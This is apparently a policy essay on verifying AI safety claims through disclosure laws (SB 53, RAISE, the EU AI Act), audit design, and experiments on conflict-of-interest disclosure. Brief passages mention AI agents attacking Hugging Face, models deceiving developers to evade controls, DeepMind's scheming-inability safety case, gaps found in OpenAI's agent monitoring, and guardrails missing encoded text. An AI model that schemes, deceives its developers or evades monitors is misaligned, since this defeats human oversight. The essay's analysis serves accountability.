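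A missing detail about a test can change what a reader concludes from the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in a dangerous ability, probably because the easier version couldn't detect it.

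Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies were not breaking a rule they knew about. The researchers chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so reports from other developers were probably less complete.

### Epistemic Norms and its measures against gaming

A vendor can fill in a checklist without doing the work behind it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code meant to make this harder. Its eight principles include reporting failures as well as successes, matching the strength of a claim to the evidence, and having an independent team try to break any major safety claim.

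The requirements increase with the stakes. A researcher exploring an early idea need only label guesses as guesses, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A company that uses a result to justify releasing a product would have to follow all eight principles, unless it documented why publishing something would be dangerous. The code has seven measures against gaming:

- Journals and funders check a random sample of published work against the files its authors promised to release.
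- A lottery picks some important safety claims for outsiders to test, so authors can't steer the testers toward their strongest results.
- Authors publish digital fingerprints of their files, which reveal later changes.
- Anyone can report an error in public, and the authors' response stays on record.
- Authors log what they withhold, why, who can see it and when they will reconsider.
- Every report on a simulated attack states the threat, the limits on the testers and what counted as success.
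- Authors disclose any special access that an outsider repeating the work wouldn't have.

The lottery would deter a vendor with many hollow claims more than a vendor with one. If outsiders test 10% of claims, a single hollow claim has a 90% chance of avoiding testing, while ten independent ones have about a 35% chance of all avoiding it. A large enough penalty might still deter a vendor with one hollow claim.

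Navaie wrote the code for research papers, but most of the measures would suit vendors. For example, a vendor could log every test before running it, which would make bad results harder to hide. Funders and journals can impose such rules on researchers, but vendors don't need a journal's approval. Navaie recognizes that a laboratory that adopts the code alone would take on burdens its competitors avoid, and suggests that buyers could require the code in their contracts.

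The evidence that the code would help is thin. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. In a separate trial of the scoring system, a second person scored three papers and mostly agreed with the first scorer. That shows people can apply the rules fairly consistently, but it doesn't show whether following them makes safety claims more accurate, and Navaie calls for trials to find out.

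### What the law requires at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that it covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report on their risk assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must give the results and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information meets the reporting requirement.

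Any buyer can read these documents, but their scope is narrow. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A hospital would not learn from the required report how often a chatbot recommends the wrong dose.

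SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large frontier developer that falsely claimed its filters block 97% of requests for help with biological weapons could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A firm that sells only guardrails could make the same false claim without violating SB 53, because it hasn't trained a frontier model, though the FTC could still act. California can also challenge safety claims under other laws. On the title page of the state's complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General lists its unfair competition and nuisance laws.

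Nobody routinely checks whether SB 53's disclosures are accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

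New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state starting January 1, 2027. The state is setting up an office to oversee them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

The EU's AI Act covers more developers. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, including test results, for the European Commission's AI Office. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their own AI systems. Some open models are exempt from both duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations, its developer must also test it against attacks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with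 fines since August 2, 2026.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including why they consider the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. This is close to the last item on the buyer's list, but the public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

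| Disclosure | Who must make it | Who receives it | Does a business buyer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and risk results | Large frontier developers | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53 summaries of risk from internal use, usually every three months | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| SB 53 incident reports | All frontier developers | The same office | No |
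| RAISE framework, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| RAISE incident reports, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | New York State | The law doesn't require it |
| EU technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models | The AI Office, on request | No |
| EU information on a model's abilities and limits | Developers of general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Only if it builds such a system |
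| Model report under the EU code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office | A summary at most |
| EU reports of serious incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The law doesn't require it |

### Reporting incidents

The three laws set different deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require developers to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred. The EU code's limits range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

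California's definition of an incident leaves out many serious failures. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

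The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries. It would qualify under California's law only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in that way, which lawyers could dispute. The attack better fits the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day deadline. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Act may not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

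A California report can also be brief. Mayer Brown (2025) lists its four required parts: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without names, so a buyer may learn how many incidents occurred but not which vendors had them.

### Objections to disclosing more

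Attackers can read disclosures too, and an attacker who learns that a guardrail misses encoded text knows how to get past it. An overall block rate, such as 94% of new requests, doesn't reveal that. But buyers also need to know about the gap so they can block encoded text some other way. A vendor could tell customers in confidence and publish the details after fixing the flaw. For details that are too dangerous to publish, STREAM suggests that the developer show them to an independent organization, such as a government AI safety institute, which contributes a statement to the public report.

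Vendors could hide embarrassing results by claiming that disclosure would be dangerous. Navaie's code would require a named committee, including outsiders, to sign each decision to withhold information and set a date to review it. Some companies already find that they can disclose more than they feared. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding other information, but both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the transparency index's point for that topic.

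Vendors also worry that candor will get them sued. Wan and colleagues think this helps explain why developers publish more about abilities than risks, since ability scores attract customers while risk results could help someone who was harmed sue. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objected that the law's ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a real problem for interviews and blog posts, but less of one where the law also requires a report, because the developer can't avoid the ban by publishing nothing.

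When disclosure is voluntary, a narrow claim is usually safer for the vendor than a broad one. A customer who has read that a guardrail fails on encoded text would struggle to argue that the vendor hid the flaw. But a list of known failures can prove that the vendor knew about a flaw and left it in place. Lawmakers could protect some disclosures, much as US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Under that rule, victims can still use the underlying facts, and companies can cooperate with investigators more freely.

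Small vendors complain instead that they can't afford the paperwork. A $100,000 outside test would cost a company with $1 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, but a company with $1 billion only 0.01%. The indexes give mixed evidence on whether larger companies disclose more. Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66 on the transparency index, well above Google and OpenAI, which are much larger. But Staufer and colleagues found that the largest AI companies disclosed the most about agent safety.

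Most of the nine items cost little to disclose, because a vendor already knows its product's version, the test dates, who paid and how many tests it ran. The expensive item is a test by skilled outsiders who adapt their attacks. Buyers could share that cost by commissioning one test of a product they all use, or accept a cheaper test when a failure would do little harm. SB 53 instead gives developers with less revenue fewer duties. That spares small companies, but a guardrail failure can hurt a hospital just as badly when the vendor is small.

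## Does disclosure correct buyers' beliefs, and who should check it?

A vendor could disclose all nine items and still leave buyers overconfident if the buyers misread the information or nobody checked it. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly outside AI. In laboratory experiments, people were too trusting of others who stayed silent and discounted biased advice too little. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported pollution much more honestly when the factories they inspected no longer chose or paid them.

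### What people infer from silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a game to test Grossman and Milgrom's prediction that buyers assume the worst about a silent seller. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

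In the experiment, senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the numbers they couldn't see. The theory predicts that receivers would treat silence as a 1 and that no sender with a higher number would stay silent. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average, and senders were right that withholding unfavorable numbers would benefit them.

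The same leniency would stop disclosure early in the invented market where four guardrails catch 97%, 90%, 80% and 60% of harmful requests. If buyers assume that a silent vendor is average, at about 82%, the vendors at 80% and 60% have no reason to publish their figures. Those two average 70%, so buyers overrate them by an average of 12 percentage points.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of skepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Buyers of safeguards rarely get that feedback either, but they could follow a fixed rule, such as scoring every unanswered question on a vendor's form as the worst possible answer.

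### Disclosing a conflict of interest

One item on the disclosure list is who paid for each test. This should warn buyers to be skeptical, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that such a warning can leave people worse off. They divided 147 university students into advisers and estimators:

1. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.
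2. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote an estimate.
3. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the estimate was accurate and others when it was too high.
4. Some estimators whose advisers wanted a high estimate saw a notice about this in large bold type, directly below the suggestion.

The groups judged six jars, worth $18.16 on average. Cain, in a dissertation also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the average results.

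| | Adviser wanted accuracy | Adviser wanted a high estimate, not disclosed | Adviser wanted a high estimate, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4.00. The gap between the suggestion and the estimate grew by only about $2.50, so estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew, and they earned less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

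Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate more to compensate. The adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The coin jars were a flawed test because nearly everyone undervalued them, so inflated advice sometimes moved an estimator closer to the truth. The average estimate with disclosure was almost exactly right, and the errors were larger partly because the estimates varied more. Disclosure also increased exaggeration in a second experiment Cain describes, in which 261 people took part and advisers suggested sale prices for four local houses. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, and advisers who wanted accuracy suggested about $204,000. Advisers who wanted high estimates suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

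A number can also influence people after they learn to distrust it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figure strongly affected students' estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference. A buyer who has seen "97%" in a brochure may likewise keep their own estimate too close to that number after reading the small print.

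Other researchers have found better results from disclosure. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms might reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain also co-wrote the original study, so the review isn't an independent check on its finding. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They also conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, but suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to keep guardrail vendors honest, because their customers rarely find out which vendors exaggerated.

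These experiments concern the disclosure of motives, only a small part of what a guardrail vendor could reveal. A buyer who learns that the vendor paid for a test knows to discount the result but not by how much. The buyer would have a better figure to use if the vendor also disclosed that the guardrail caught 99% of public requests and 94% of new ones. Disclosing results should therefore correct beliefs more reliably than disclosing motives, though neither coin-jar experiment tested this.

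### Labels for devices and AI products

Research on security labels for internet-connected devices comes closer to a buyer's decision. In 2021, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues showed 1,371 online participants the kinds of facts a label might contain, such as whether the maker sells users' data. Participants generally recognized which facts meant more risk, but their willingness to buy did not always match the risk they saw, sometimes because they thought a safer feature would make the device harder to use.

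The label must also be short enough to use. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports what study participants wanted from a summary of an AI system's risks and benefits. Some wanted to understand a service's safety before buying it, often under time pressure. A developer suggested a star rating, while a compliance expert wanted the risk level and the reasoning behind it. Stars would be quicker to read but wouldn't show a buyer whether a guardrail had failed on pictures or on encoded text.

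None of these studies measured whether professional buyers' beliefs about a safeguard became more accurate. A hospital's purchasing team might be more skeptical than students in a coin-jar experiment, or it might be just as lenient and busier. Researchers could test this by giving some purchasing staff only the claim that a guardrail "blocks 97% of harmful requests" and giving others the full disclosure. They could then ask both groups how many of 100 new requests the guardrail would block, and compare their answers with the number it actually blocked.

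### Auditors in Gujarat

Better-informed buyers still need someone to check whether the disclosed figures are true. Vendors usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors.

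Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired its own auditor. The rules included several protections: auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that an honest one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

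The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
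3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where a factory appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

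Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories improved the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

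The experiment is unusually good evidence that incentives can inflate safety claims. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so a difference in skill or character can't explain the result. But Duflo and colleagues measured what auditors reported, not what anyone believed. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the audits were unreliable, and the regulator hardly used them. An AI buyer who doesn't know how an auditor makes money might be easier to mislead.

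Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor could still profit from leniency by winning repeat business if factories still chose their auditors. Some dishonesty remained under the new system, with auditors reporting 39% of their smoke readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

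### Which parts would work for AI

AI vendors could pay into a common pool, and its administrator could assign auditors at random for a fixed fee. The same arrangement could be used whatever the auditors measure. The fee would have to cover the cost of a serious test, because in Gujarat a low price was a sign that auditors were skipping work.

The repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI guardrails. The colleges measured at the same places and with the same methods as the auditors, and the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter of smoke. No law limits how many harmful requests a guardrail may miss, and a score on one set of requests may not apply to another.

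A test that sends a fixed list of requests to a guardrail is easier to repeat than a test that uses smoke, because the vendor can preserve the exact version of the guardrail and a second team can send it the same requests. The second team would quickly discover invented results. But agreement between the teams wouldn't show that the list resembled real attacks, since both could have run the same weak test.

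When attacks are open-ended, paying auditors according to their agreement would be unfair, because an honest auditor could look inaccurate just for finding different flaws from the other team. Suppose a guardrail has 20 serious flaws, and each of two skilled teams has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. On average, each team would find six flaws, but they would have fewer than two in common.

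Whoever runs the pool could plant flaws instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A vendor could supply a deliberately weakened guardrail for one in ten audits, chosen at random. An auditor who passed every product without testing it would then have about a 65% chance of being caught within ten audits (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The pool could also publish how many planted flaws each auditor found, so buyers could tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

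### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

Some safety claims depend on a long argument rather than a score, and they have to be checked differently. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

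DeepMind had not stated how confident it was in its main claim, so the reviewers had no confidence level to correct. Instead, they judged how strongly its test results supported two versions of the claim. They found moderate support for the narrow version, that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the broad version, that it lacked those abilities in real use. A reader who took the tests as proof of the broad version would have overrated the evidence.

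The reviewers also found that important parts of the claim were undefined. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and guardrails. It said the case covered internal use but did not specify which employees would use the model or for what. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold for severe harm, such as losses above $1 billion from one incident.

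The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and its tests, and called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. They judged it by the strict standard suited to a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. If it was only research, some of the gaps matter less. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe. This counteracts an author's bias toward a favorable conclusion, but it also makes reviewers likely to find fault with any safety case.

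Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on their review. A developer would need about 16 full-time reviewers to do the same work in a week, which is how long some OpenAI testers reportedly had for a new model, and even that might not be enough because some steps have to follow others. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and spent part of their time working out information that the company might already have had. More cooperation could make a review faster, but a serious one would still have to begin well before launch.

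### Access and independence

Outsiders with deep access can check things that a published document doesn't cover. In October 2026, Rein and Kaufman reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that such access had let them find gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents as it stood on July 21.

When a company grants access voluntarily, evaluators who want future access have a reason to soften their criticism, because the company can refuse next time. METR acknowledged considering the risk of discouraging other companies when it wrote about the Hugging Face attack. Barrett and colleagues likewise worried that criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, because developers could no longer shut out a critical evaluator.

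Long contact with a company can bias an evaluator even when their access isn't under threat. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least some of this bias. But those auditors visited each factory for about a day, three times a year, whereas an evaluator who worked inside an AI company for months would know its staff far better. Rotating evaluators regularly and adding a second team outside the company could help, though rotation under Gujarat's old system didn't stop false reports.

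### The options for checking

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | They can test the product on their own kinds of requests | Few can attack it as skillfully as an expert |
| Auditors whom the vendor chooses | The vendor can give them access to its code and staff | They may win more business by being lenient |
| Auditors whom a common pool assigns and pays | Vendors can't shop around for an easy audit | Someone must run the pool and check the auditors |
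| Government testers | They don't depend on the vendor for income | Their priorities can change with the government |
| An industry standards body | Developers could contribute expertise and agree on common tests | The companies it tests might control its rules and budget |
| Rival developers | They have the skill and a commercial reason to find flaws | They might exaggerate flaws, or agree to go easy on one another |

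A buyer can catch a large exaggeration with a small test. Suppose a hospital writes 20 new harmful requests that the guardrail is supposed to stop, and rejects the product if it misses four or more. A guardrail that catches 97% of such requests would fail this test about 0.3% of the time, while one that catches 60% would fail about 98% of the time. The hospital would need a much larger test to distinguish 97% from 94%, and expert help to learn how well the guardrail works against determined attackers.

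Government testers can work without a vendor's cooperation, as GAO did. But to help buyers choose a product, a government would have to publish results for each product and version, which GAO did not do, and repeat the tests when vendors changed their models.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the talks grew out of an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to have "employee-like access", and Elon Musk wanted competing developers to test one another's models. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a proposal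 in the House of Representatives that would require the largest developers to embed outside evaluators.

The Gujarat experiment gives only limited support to an industry-run body. Such a body could assign testers and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, but the factories there did not control the fund or set the standard. Developers that controlled both could choose tests they expected to pass. The proposed body would test the most advanced models, so a hospital that bought a guardrail from a small vendor would still need other evidence.

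### When an audit becomes another badge

A graded audit scheme could tell buyers how thoroughly an auditor had checked a product. The lowest grade might mean that the auditor had read the vendor's documents, a middle grade that they had repeated the vendor's tests, and the highest that they had attacked the safeguard with access to its code. But buyers could easily think the grade measured safety rather than thoroughness, so a guardrail that did badly in the most thorough audit might look better than one that did well in the least thorough. The scheme would therefore have to print each audit's result next to its grade.

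Audit results also need to have consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior by themselves. She wants measurement standards, a way to notify the relevant outsiders when a product fails, a duty to fix what testers find and clear responsibility for each step. Otherwise, she warned, the evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". Rubio-Licht argues that a developer whose model fails should have to fix it or not release it, but notes that the Trump administration doesn't share the industry's view of the risks. Barrett and colleagues similarly think safety cases help only in organizations that use them to understand risks rather than to satisfy a requirement.

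Factories in Gujarat polluted less once their auditors became more honest, but they also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity. AI buyers have less power over vendors, but they can refuse to buy. To know which vendors to refuse, they need to see failed audits as well as passed ones. A pool could publish every result, including those of vendors that withdraw their product partway through an audit.
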